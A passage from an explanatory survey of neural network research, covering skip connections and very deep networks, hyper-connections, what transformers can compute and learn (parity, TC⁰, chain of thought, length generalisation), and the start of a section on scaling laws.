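Networks with more connections learned more functions on average, but networks with the same number of connections varied widely, and some sparse ones learned more than denser ones. Loops of two or three units increased the number of functions learned, and units with no outgoing connections to the other three reduced it. Talpir and Schneidman trained a separate network on half of the wirings to predict the share of functions that the others could learn. Its predictions were poor when based only on the number of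 connections, but nearly perfect when based on how often each of the 16 possible three-unit patterns, or motifs, occurred in the wiring.

This comparison unfairly favors the motif counts, because they already determine the number of connections and, for four units, describe most of the wiring. Many of the 4,096 wirings also differ only in how the units are numbered, so a random split puts copies of the same wiring in both halves. Three counts alone (connections, two-unit loops and three-unit loops) gave most of the same predictive power, which is a more informative result.

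Larger networks showed a similar pattern. Talpir and Schneidman trained networks of up to 100 units, ten of which received input, on random functions of ten bits. Randomly connected networks did much better than networks without loops that had the same number of units and a similar number of connections. Adding three-unit loops improved the random networks further, except for the largest and densest ones, which already had many.

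Loops matter partly because these networks receive their input only once, as the units' initial states. Each update replaces a unit's state with a function of the states of the units that feed it, so after three updates an input bit can affect the output only through a path of exactly three connections. Without loops, four units can form at most one such path, so the output depends on at most one of the four bits and the network can compute only four of the 65,536 possible functions. Loops keep the input circulating until it reaches the output unit. Connections from a unit to itself can do the same, and they noticeably improved the three-unit networks in which Talpir and Schneidman allowed them.

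## What do skip connections do for very deep networks?

Adding layers enlarges the set of functions a network can represent, but beyond some depth an ordinary network fits even its training data worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) call this the degradation problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained plain convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. A 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training images and new ones, and with 110 layers the error stayed above 60%.

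In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the 56-layer network's higher training error is optimisation error. Overfitting can't be the cause, because a network that overfits does well on its training data. A lack of capacity can't be the cause either, because the trained 20-layer network could be copied into the 56-layer one, with the 36 extra layers set to pass their input on unchanged. A ReLU layer does this if each unit has weight 1 on its counterpart in the layer before and 0 on everything else, since its inputs come from earlier ReLU units and are never negative. The 56-layer network would then have exactly the training error of the 20-layer one, so weights at least that good exist and training failed to find them.

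He and colleagues' remedy was to make doing nothing easy. A skip connection carries the input $x$ of a block of two or three layers past the block and adds it to the block's output:

$$y=x+F(x).$$

The layers only have to learn the change $F(x)$, and if no change is needed, training can push their weights towards zero. Networks built this way are called residual networks, or ResNets. The skip connections have no weights of their own, so a plain network and the matching residual network have the same depth and the same number of units and weights. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

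Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, removed the skip connections from ResNets and trained both versions for longer on CIFAR-10:

| Layers | Training error, plain | Training error, with skips | Test error, plain | Test error, with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56% | 0.29% | 8.18% | 7.37% |
| 56 | 6.49% | 0.05% | 13.31% | 5.89% |
| 56, smaller steps for the plain network | 0.70% | 0.05% | 10.83% | 5.89% |
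| 110, smaller steps for the plain network | 8.73% | 0.04% | 16.44% | 5.79% |

When training started with steps a tenth as large, the 56-layer plain network fitted its training data almost as well as the 20-layer one. Much of the degradation at that depth therefore came from steps too large for a plain network. Smaller steps were not enough at 110 layers, and Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer plain network even with very small steps.

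Skip connections do not always stop training loss from rising as layers are added. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without skip connections and by about 1.5 with them. Skip connections also do not prevent overfitting. He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer residual network to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer one.

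### Multiplying fifty factors

The backward pass multiplies the gradient by another factor at each layer. If every factor is 0.9, the gradient that reaches the first of 50 layers is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its original size, which is called a vanishing gradient. If every factor is 1.1, the gradient grows about 117-fold, which is called an exploding gradient.

With a skip connection, the factor for a block is $1+F'(x)$ instead of $F'(x)$. For two blocks with slopes $a$ and $b$, the product is

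$$(1+a)(1+b)=1+a+b+ab.$$

The 1 comes from the route that bypasses both blocks, and it remains no matter how many blocks there are. If 50 blocks each have a slope of 0.01, the gradient is multiplied by 1.64, whereas without skip connections it would practically disappear. But skip connections can make gradients explode. If the slopes are 0.9, each block multiplies the gradient by 1.9, and 50 blocks multiply it by almost $10^{14}$. The blocks therefore have to make small changes at first, or something else has to control the scale.

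One way to control the size of the signal is to choose the variance of the initial weights. A ReLU unit outputs zero about half the time, which halves the average squared signal. If a unit has $N$ inputs, initial weights with variance $2/N$ compensate exactly, whereas a variance of $1/N$ would halve the average squared signal at every layer. Another way is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of examples to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift.

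He and colleagues already used both remedies in their plain networks and found that the gradients had a healthy size, so they thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be causing the degradation. Training for three times as long did not remove the degradation.

### Gradients that resemble noise

A gradient can have the right size and still be of little use. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained ReLU networks with 200 units per layer and a single number as input, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Such gradients mostly cancel when averaged over a batch, and a step that helps with one example may not help with a similar one.

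The correlation between the gradients for two inputs halves with every layer. A gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all switched on. A typical input switches on half the units in a layer, and two typical inputs both switch on the same quarter of the layer. So each layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After ten layers the correlation is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001.

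A skip connection adds a route that is open for every input. The correlation then falls by a quarter per layer instead of a half, which is still exponential decay but leaves 0.056 after ten layers. Adding batch normalisation to the skip connections makes a larger difference. The sum of the layers' outputs grows with depth, and normalisation divides it by a larger number before each successive block, so later blocks change the gradient less. For a residual network of 100 layers whose block outputs are also multiplied by 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7, whereas in a plain network of that depth it is indistinguishable from zero.

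In plain networks without batch normalisation, most units in the 50th layer are either on for every input or off for every input, so they contribute no useful nonlinearity. Normalisation makes them respond to differences between inputs, but this also breaks up the gradients into noise. That could explain why He and colleagues' plain networks trained badly even though their gradients were a healthy size. However, the theory covers only the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the noise to decrease later.

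They tested the explanation by removing the noise without adding skip connections. Each unit gets a partner that receives the same input with the opposite sign, and the two start with opposite output weights $W$ and $-W$. Since

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=Wx,$$

the whole network is linear at first, and its gradient is the same for every input. It becomes nonlinear once training changes the two sets of weights differently. On CIFAR-10, networks of up to 198 layers trained this way did about as well as ResNets, while an ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier, which gets about 40% right.

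### Ten thousand layers without skip connections

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers without skip connections or batch normalisation, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function.

The method depends on the overall size of the initial weights and on the weight matrices being orthogonal. If the weights are too small, different inputs become more alike from layer to layer and the gradients vanish. If they are too large, similar inputs become less alike and the gradients explode. Signals can travel through any number of layers at the boundary between these regimes. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every input vector. Random Gaussian matrices preserve length only on average, so they stretch some directions and shrink others, and these differences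 multiply over thousands of layers.

With a first version of the orthogonal weights, the networks fitted all the training images, but test accuracy fell as depth increased. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial detail, since only patterns that were nearly uniform across the image survived so many layers. A version that concentrates each filter's initial weights at its centre prevented the decline. These experiments show that a plain network with 10,000 layers can be trained, but they don't show that so much depth improves image classification.

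Skip connections are the less demanding solution. According to *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018), a plain network needs orthogonal weights and a tanh-like function to preserve signals in this way, but a residual network can use many nonlinear functions if the variance of its initial weights shrinks in proportion to the number of skip connections. In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), adjusting both the initial weights and the nonlinear functions allowed networks without skip connections to train on ImageNet about as fast as standard ResNets, with slightly lower accuracy on new images. But this required K-FAC, a more elaborate optimiser than SGD.

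Extra units can help too. Li and colleagues plotted the loss on flat two-dimensional slices around the trained weights. For the 56-layer network without skip connections, the surface was chaotic, with large regions where the gradient did not point towards the solution. Adding skip connections made the surface smooth, and so did using up to eight times as many filters per layer. Each slice shows only two of a huge number of directions, but Li and colleagues also measured the curvature in all directions and found no important bumps missing from the plots.

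### Later layers that add little

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use skip connections. In the usual design, called pre-norm, each layer normalises a copy of the running sum, computes something from it and adds the result to the sum. This creates a new problem in very deep networks, because later layers can change the sum by a smaller and smaller fraction. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the sum has length 10 after 100 layers, so the next layer changes it by only a tenth. After 400 layers, the next layer changes the sum by only a twentieth.

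Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The contributions dropped sharply relative to the running sum around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, although it affected the model's next prediction. Training could offset the growing sum by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with a penalty on large weights.

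*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found, in controlled experiments, that deeper pre-norm models make less use of their layers, and argues that the last layers of a very deep model pass their input on almost unchanged. Skip connections make this so easy that layers can be wasted, whereas the plain networks trained by He and colleagues could not learn to do it even when it would have helped.

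One remedy divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's position, which slows the growth of the sum. Another starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that networks grown this way use their later layers more, even when the two remedies are combined.

The first remedy stopped working at greater depths. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares language models of up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, while models with the square-root scaling got worse beyond 96. Models that normalise the sum after each addition failed to train from 192 layers on. LayerRoPE, a new design that widens the running sum instead of damping it, kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method did not change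 the ranking, but the main comparison has only one run per method at 512 layers.

### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single running sum with several parallel running sums, or streams, usually four. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and adds its output back to them with another set of weights. A small matrix also mixes the streams between layers. The layers stay the same size, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

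In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that mixing the streams accounts for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. But mixing also makes training unstable, because the mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer, just as gradients do. If every row of each matrix adds up to 1.2, a signal that is equal in all the streams grows about 9,000-fold over 50 layers. In a language model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers measured amplification of up to about 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

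Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns all add up to 1. For two streams, an example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the streams hold 10 and 0, they hold 9 and 1 afterwards, and the total is still 10. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so the total stays the same at every depth. But the difference between the streams shrinks by a fifth each time in this example, unless the layers write new differences.

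To obtain such a matrix, mHC makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, but it reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to about 1.6. The final training loss was 0.021 below that of the ordinary residual model, and training took 6.7% longer. The table gives scores on five standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary skip connections | Hyper-connections | mHC |
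|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The unconstrained version already achieved most of the gains, so the constraint mainly improves stability. DeepSeek has since adopted mHC in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

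*Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a method from the team behind the Kimi language models that gives each layer a weighted average of all the earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. The method is meant to counter each layer's shrinking share of that sum, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The weights depend on the input and on a vector that the layer learns, so a late layer can still draw mainly on one early layer. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so another version saves memory by adding up the outputs within blocks of layers and averaging over the blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using this version in a large language model, with eight layers per block.

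### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, networks usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. They combined skip connections with a smooth variant of the ReLU and layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer separately for each example. The agents had to reach given goals without demonstrations, and their score was the time they spent near the goal.

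Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times higher than 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks and more than 50 times higher on some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers and walked upright with 16. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze.

Depth also helped more than width. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared the two, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048 units. The wide network has about 35 million parameters, while even a network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million.

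Part of the benefit comes from better data, because an agent with a deeper network explores more. To separate this from depth's effect on learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third network was also deep, but both did poorly when the third was shallow. Depth therefore helped the network learn from good data but could not make up for poor data.

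Skip connections did not make depth useful in every setting. With temporal-difference methods, which learn by comparing successive predictions of future reward, going beyond 4 layers either did not improve performance or reduced it. Depth also gave little benefit when the agents learned from a fixed dataset instead of exploring. At 1,024 layers, the network that chooses actions was unstable at the start of training, so Wang and colleagues kept it at 512 layers and used 1,024 only for the networks that evaluate actions.

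## What can transformers compute, and which of it do they learn?

In most of the networks described so far, training fixes the strength of each connection, which is then the same for every input. A transformer also has connections whose strengths it recalculates for each input. It works on a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or bits, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. A mechanism called attention connects the positions.

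In each layer, position $i$ multiplies its vector $y_i$ by three trained matrices to get a query $Qy_i$, a key $Ky_i$ and a value $Vy_i$. The strength of the connection from position $j$ to position $i$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{(Qy_i)\cdot(Ky_j)}}{\sum_m e^{(Qy_i)\cdot(Ky_m)}}.$$

Position $i$ then receives the weighted average $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}Vy_j$. If the scores between its query and the keys of three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the connection strengths are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If different tokens change the scores to 0, 0 and 2, the strong connection moves from the first position to the third, although the trained weights stay the same.

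A layer usually has several sets of these matrices, called heads. After attention, a small fully connected network processes each position separately. All positions share the same weights, as in a convolutional network, so the same transformer can take inputs of different lengths. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so each token's vector includes a positional encoding, which marks its place in the sequence. Many language models use a causal mask, which removes connections from later positions to earlier ones.

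Connections that depend on the input can replace a huge number of units. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson studied a family of lookup tasks whose difficulty depends on a number $m$ (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026). One attention head solves them with a width proportional to $m$. If attention must average all positions equally, a transformer with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers needs a width of at least the order of $2^m/(D(p+m))$. For $m=30$, four layers and 16-bit numbers, that is about 5.8 million units instead of about 30, ignoring constants. They found the same gap when they trained both kinds of transformer.

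### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, so the number of successive steps in one pass depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the transformer has on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, which is enough to store a position in the sequence (11 bits for 2,048 tokens).

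TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Each gate is a threshold unit with any number of inputs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, a single program that uses little memory must also be able to write out the circuit for every input length. Parity is in TC⁰ because the hand-built network with one hidden threshold unit per bit is such a circuit.

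Problems that seem to need a long chain of dependent steps probably lie outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token in a list specifies a way to rearrange them. The task is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. Someone reading the list in order only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements the cups are in. But this problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰. As Altabaa and colleagues note, a transformer of fixed depth therefore cannot solve it for lists of every length unless the two classes are equal, which complexity theorists consider unlikely but have not ruled out. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations, which lies outside TC⁰ if any efficiently solvable problem does.

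Adding units does not remove the limit. A wider transformer with the same number of layers corresponds to a wider circuit of the same depth, so it stays within TC⁰ as long as its width grows only polynomially with input length. More precise arithmetic does not help either, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to far more digits than any practical computer would use.

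Extra layers do help, even if their number grows slowly. In the cup problem, a layer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, halving the list. Ten such layers are enough for 1,024 rearrangements, and doubling the list adds one more. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that Merrill and Sabharwal's methods extend to transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. These can compute everything in a larger class, TC¹, which includes deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. If the depth can grow polynomially, transformers can compute every function that has an efficient algorithm.

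Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns exact solutions for arbitrarily long inputs, so it doesn't rule out a particular transformer solving short cases. It also gives only an upper limit, so a transformer may still be unable to represent or learn a problem in TC⁰.

### Parity in two layers

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that computes the parity of any number of bits. The input is a marker token at position 0 followed by the bits at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $n$ be the total number of tokens and $k$ the number of 1s.

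The first attention layer averages all positions equally, which gives every position the numbers $k/n$ and $1/n$. Each position $i$ then uses three ReLU units to compute

$$\frac1n\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)\big].$$

This is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else. The input 10110 has three 1s, so only position 3 is active. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the marker takes the difference between their outputs. The result is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if it is even.

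Chiang and Cholak ran this transformer on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes, but the probability it gives the correct answer is barely above one half. With 100 tokens and a typical choice of the one free constant, that probability is about 0.50004. Hahn proved in 2020 that flipping one bit of $n$ changes a transformer's output by at most the order of $1/n$, under assumptions that layer normalisation can violate. Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it can magnify a tiny difference. With normalisation, Chiang and Cholak could bring the probability of the correct answer as close to 1 as they liked, but only by leaving out the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another hand-built solution, with three layers.

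Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as the hand-built one. None learned parity under any of the many settings they tried. One reason is that the hand-built weights have to be precise. The weight used to count the 1s has to equal 1. If it is 1.01, a string with 100 ones activates position 101 instead of position 100, and the answer flips. When they varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble finding the correct value even from nearby.

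Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update an internal state. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which these networks learned parity easily and still computed it correctly on inputs longer than those they were trained on. A recurrent network only has to learn to flip its state whenever it reads a 1, because it applies the same update rule at every token, however long the input is.

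### Sharp, isolated solutions

Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way when inputs are long. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. It is $n$ for parity of $n$ bits, because flipping any bit changes the output, and 1 for the function that returns the first bit. For majority, which outputs 1 when most bits are 1, it grows only as $\sqrt n$, because a single flip can change the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal.

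Attention spreads its strength over many positions, so each bit typically has little influence. A sensitive function therefore needs large weights or a large magnification by the normalisation steps. If $B$ is the total magnification, $H$ the number of heads and $C$ a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, then

$$C\cdot\mathbb E[B^2]\ \ge\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn.$$

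For parity, the right-hand side is about 5 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000, so the same weights must magnify more as inputs get longer. Normalisation magnifies strongly only when it divides by a number close to zero, and a small change to the weights can change that number by a large factor.

Hahn and Rofin measured the fragility by moving the weights a small distance in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. Their theorem shows that, for a transformer much wider than it is deep that computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, this change is close to 1 or larger on long enough inputs, however small the move. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1, so on such inputs even a tiny error in the weights makes the transformer about as bad as a constant guess. The theorem gives no such bound for majority or for the first bit.

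The theorem concerns the limit of long inputs and does not describe how training proceeds. Some transformers do learn parity at a fixed, short length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and kept only the successful runs. The solutions for parity became sharper as length increased, while those for the other functions were far flatter. At 25 bits, the average sharpness across 39 successful runs rose abruptly when the loss fell to zero.

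In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reported less success training a four-layer transformer on parity. They used 65,536 training examples of only eight bits each, and across five runs the network classified between 50% and 59% of them correctly. Their transformer used a causal mask and a different positional encoding from Hahn and Rofin's, but neither paper isolates the cause of the different results. Since the network failed on its training data, the obstacle was optimisation rather than a shortage of examples.

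Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it occupy zero volume in weight space. Majority has a huge number of them, and transformers learned it reliably in the paper's experiments.

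The volume argument can't be the whole explanation, because it also rules out the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn fairly easily. The theorem requires one setting of the weights to answer with a fixed margin at every length, but a network that only has to handle the lengths it trains on doesn't need to meet this requirement. Average sensitivity better distinguishes the first-bit function from parity, since it stays at 1 for the first bit but grows with input length for parity.

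### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also write down intermediate results, called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, and read them back before it answers. Each new token triggers another pass through all the layers, so the number of successive steps grows with the amount of text. In the cup problem, the transformer can write the new arrangement after each move, so each step is a simple lookup. According to Abbe and colleagues, a transformer can compute every function that has an efficient algorithm if it writes a polynomial number of tokens, but with only a logarithmic number it stays within TC⁰.

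A transformer can already represent parity in one pass, so written steps help mainly by making parity easier to learn. The steps can be the parities of the first bit, the first two bits and so on, like the extra labels in Daniely's example. For the input 1011, they are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the input is. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to write these steps, the solutions remained flat even for inputs of about 300 bits.

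In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already tested intermediate labels on images. They showed a network several pictures of lines and trained it to output the parity of the answers to a simple yes-or-no question about each line's angle. Training failed at about four pictures when the network got only the final label, but it still worked when each picture was labeled too.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved how much such labels can help a transformer. The transformer must learn the parity of $k$ unknown bits among $d$, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The steps form a tree, which multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the answer. The training data include the correct value of every product.

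To compute a product $ab$, the one-layer transformer only has to give $a$ and $b$ half of the attention each. A fixed function $\phi$, with $\phi(0)=-1$ and $\phi(\pm1)=1$, then turns the average $(a+b)/2$ into $ab$. Attention starts out uniform, and the gradient depends on how strongly the target value of a step correlates with the product of each pair of earlier values. This correlation is 1 for the correct pair and around $1/\sqrt N$ for an unrelated pair, where $N$ is the number of examples. One gradient step is therefore enough to find all the right connections with somewhat more than $d^2$ examples. This assumes teacher forcing, which means that the transformer receives the correct earlier steps during training.

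The experiments used 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples. When the answer depended on 32 of the bits, a transformer trained only on the final answer made no progress, and adding layers did not help. When it was trained with labels for the intermediate steps but had to build on its own earlier outputs, errors accumulated and the final answer never became better than a guess. It solved the task with teacher forcing, and also without it when a filter blocked each level of the tree until the level below gave usable results. The labels make the task much easier than ordinary parity learning, because whoever supplies them already knows which bits matter and in which order to combine them.

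Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied how many training examples a one-layer transformer needs to learn the parity of $k$ bits among $n$. In their setting, the transformer can represent this function without written steps. But if it has too little memory to store on the order of $nk$ bits, and SGD passes over the data only a fixed number of times, it needs exponentially many examples in $k$ to do better than guessing. With written steps, the number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to $n$. The lower bound relies on the limited memory, so it does not cover much larger transformers.

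As in a staircase function, each running parity makes the next relevant bit detectable. Training then strengthens attention to that bit until it receives almost all the attention. In the trained networks, each written step connected mainly to the one input bit it needed, so training had in effect produced a sparse wiring.

With 100 input bits, a standard transformer with one layer and one head learned parities of 20 to 100 bits when trained on written intermediate steps. Without the steps, it failed to learn within the limit on examples once the parity depended on four bits. Repeating the examples partly made up for the missing steps. When six of 20 bits were relevant, nearly all the transformers that Wen and colleagues tried learned from 10,000 examples repeated up to 1,000 times, and extra heads helped more than extra layers. Training with steps needed only five passes through the data.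 More data did not always help, since one transformer learned from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million.

### Targets that depend on many tokens at once

Other targets besides parity also give no signal until the learner considers many tokens together. Abbe and colleagues measure this with the globality degree, the smallest number of tokens that carry noticeable information about the label, given how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a standard transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if this number stays bounded as the input grows.

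In the main example from Abbe and colleagues, a transformer gets a list of links between $2n$ points and must decide whether two marked points are on the same ring. The links form either one ring of $2n$ points or two rings of $n$. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, and the training time grew roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest one did not learn the task within 100,000 steps when $n$ was 7 or more. For a variant with one or three rings, they proved that gradient descent fails on transformers of any polynomial size.

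The other half of the conjecture predicts that transformers can efficiently learn the parity of all the bits. The token counts include the number of 1s, which determines the parity, so parity has the lowest possible globality degree. But the trained transformers in the experiments above struggled with it. This suggests that a low globality degree is not sufficient for efficient learning in practice, although experiments at a few lengths can't refute a claim about growth.

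Writing out intermediate steps can lower the degree. If the transformer walks around the ring from one marked point and writes down each point it reaches, the degree falls to 3, and transformers learned this version of the task easily. But the proof of failure still holds for a transformer that can write a polynomial number of tokens if it is trained only on the final answer, without labels for the steps.

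### Longer inputs than in training

A transformer can do well at the lengths it trained on and still fail on longer inputs. Chiang and Cholak found this even for the function that returns the first bit of a string. Transformers trained on strings of 10 bits did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. If the first position has an attention score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0, the first gets 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, keeps that share from shrinking, and every transformer they trained with this change reached perfect accuracy at 1,000 bits. The same change improved machine translation of long sentences by models trained only on short ones.

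Transformers that learn to write out their steps can also fail on problems longer than those they were trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to write out walks of 6 steps around a ring, which it did perfectly, but it could not manage walks of 12. It succeeded after they changed the connections so that each new step could use only the question and the latest step. With a similar restriction, a transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits worked for up to 50 or 55 bits, and one trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits worked for 18.

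Altabaa and colleagues (2026) compared what transformers can represent with what they learn on a range of tasks. To test ordinary learning, they trained one four-layer design separately at each input size up to 256. To test whether learning carries over to longer inputs, they trained 27 designs, combining three model sizes with nine positional encodings, on inputs up to size 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They also tested five language models, with reasoning switched off, on inputs up to size 128. A "yes" in the last three columns means that at least one run or model scored above 90%. For tasks with yes-or-no answers, the scale is set so that guessing scores zero.

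| Task | In TC⁰ | Learned | Works on longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Are most bits 1? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Parity | yes | no | no | no |
| One lookup by content | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Two lookups in a row | yes | no | no | no |
| Adding two binary numbers | yes | no | no | no |
| Matching brackets of one kind, nested to any depth | yes | no | yes | no |
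| Is a given link in the graph? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Are two points in the graph connected? | believed not | no | no | no |

TC⁰ contains 17 of the 19 tasks in the full set, but the four-layer transformer learned only eight. Some of the failures clearly came from training. When trained on the final answer alone, the transformer could not learn to check whether a graph contains a given link, but it could when the training data included an answer for every link. Accuracy on binary addition varied widely between runs and improved with more data.

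Success on longer inputs depended heavily on the positional encoding, and no encoding was best for every task. Only five of the 27 designs could do a single lookup. For nested brackets, only one run of one design succeeded, and that design had no positional encoding. This explains why the table shows a success on longer bracket inputs but a failure in ordinary learning, where Altabaa and colleagues tried only one encoding.

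The language models failed on majority at size 128, although much smaller transformers trained for the task solved it at size 256. The basic architecture therefore can't explain the failure, and Altabaa and colleagues point to the training data, the training methods and how the models split text into tokens. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, by then an older OpenAI model, solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. It still failed on binary addition and nested brackets, though the brackets may have been hard mainly because of the answer format.

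## Does size or shape matter more in large language models?

A language model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

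Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on a transformer's size and shape. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss on new text followed

$$L(N)\approx\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

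where $N$ is the number of parameters. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

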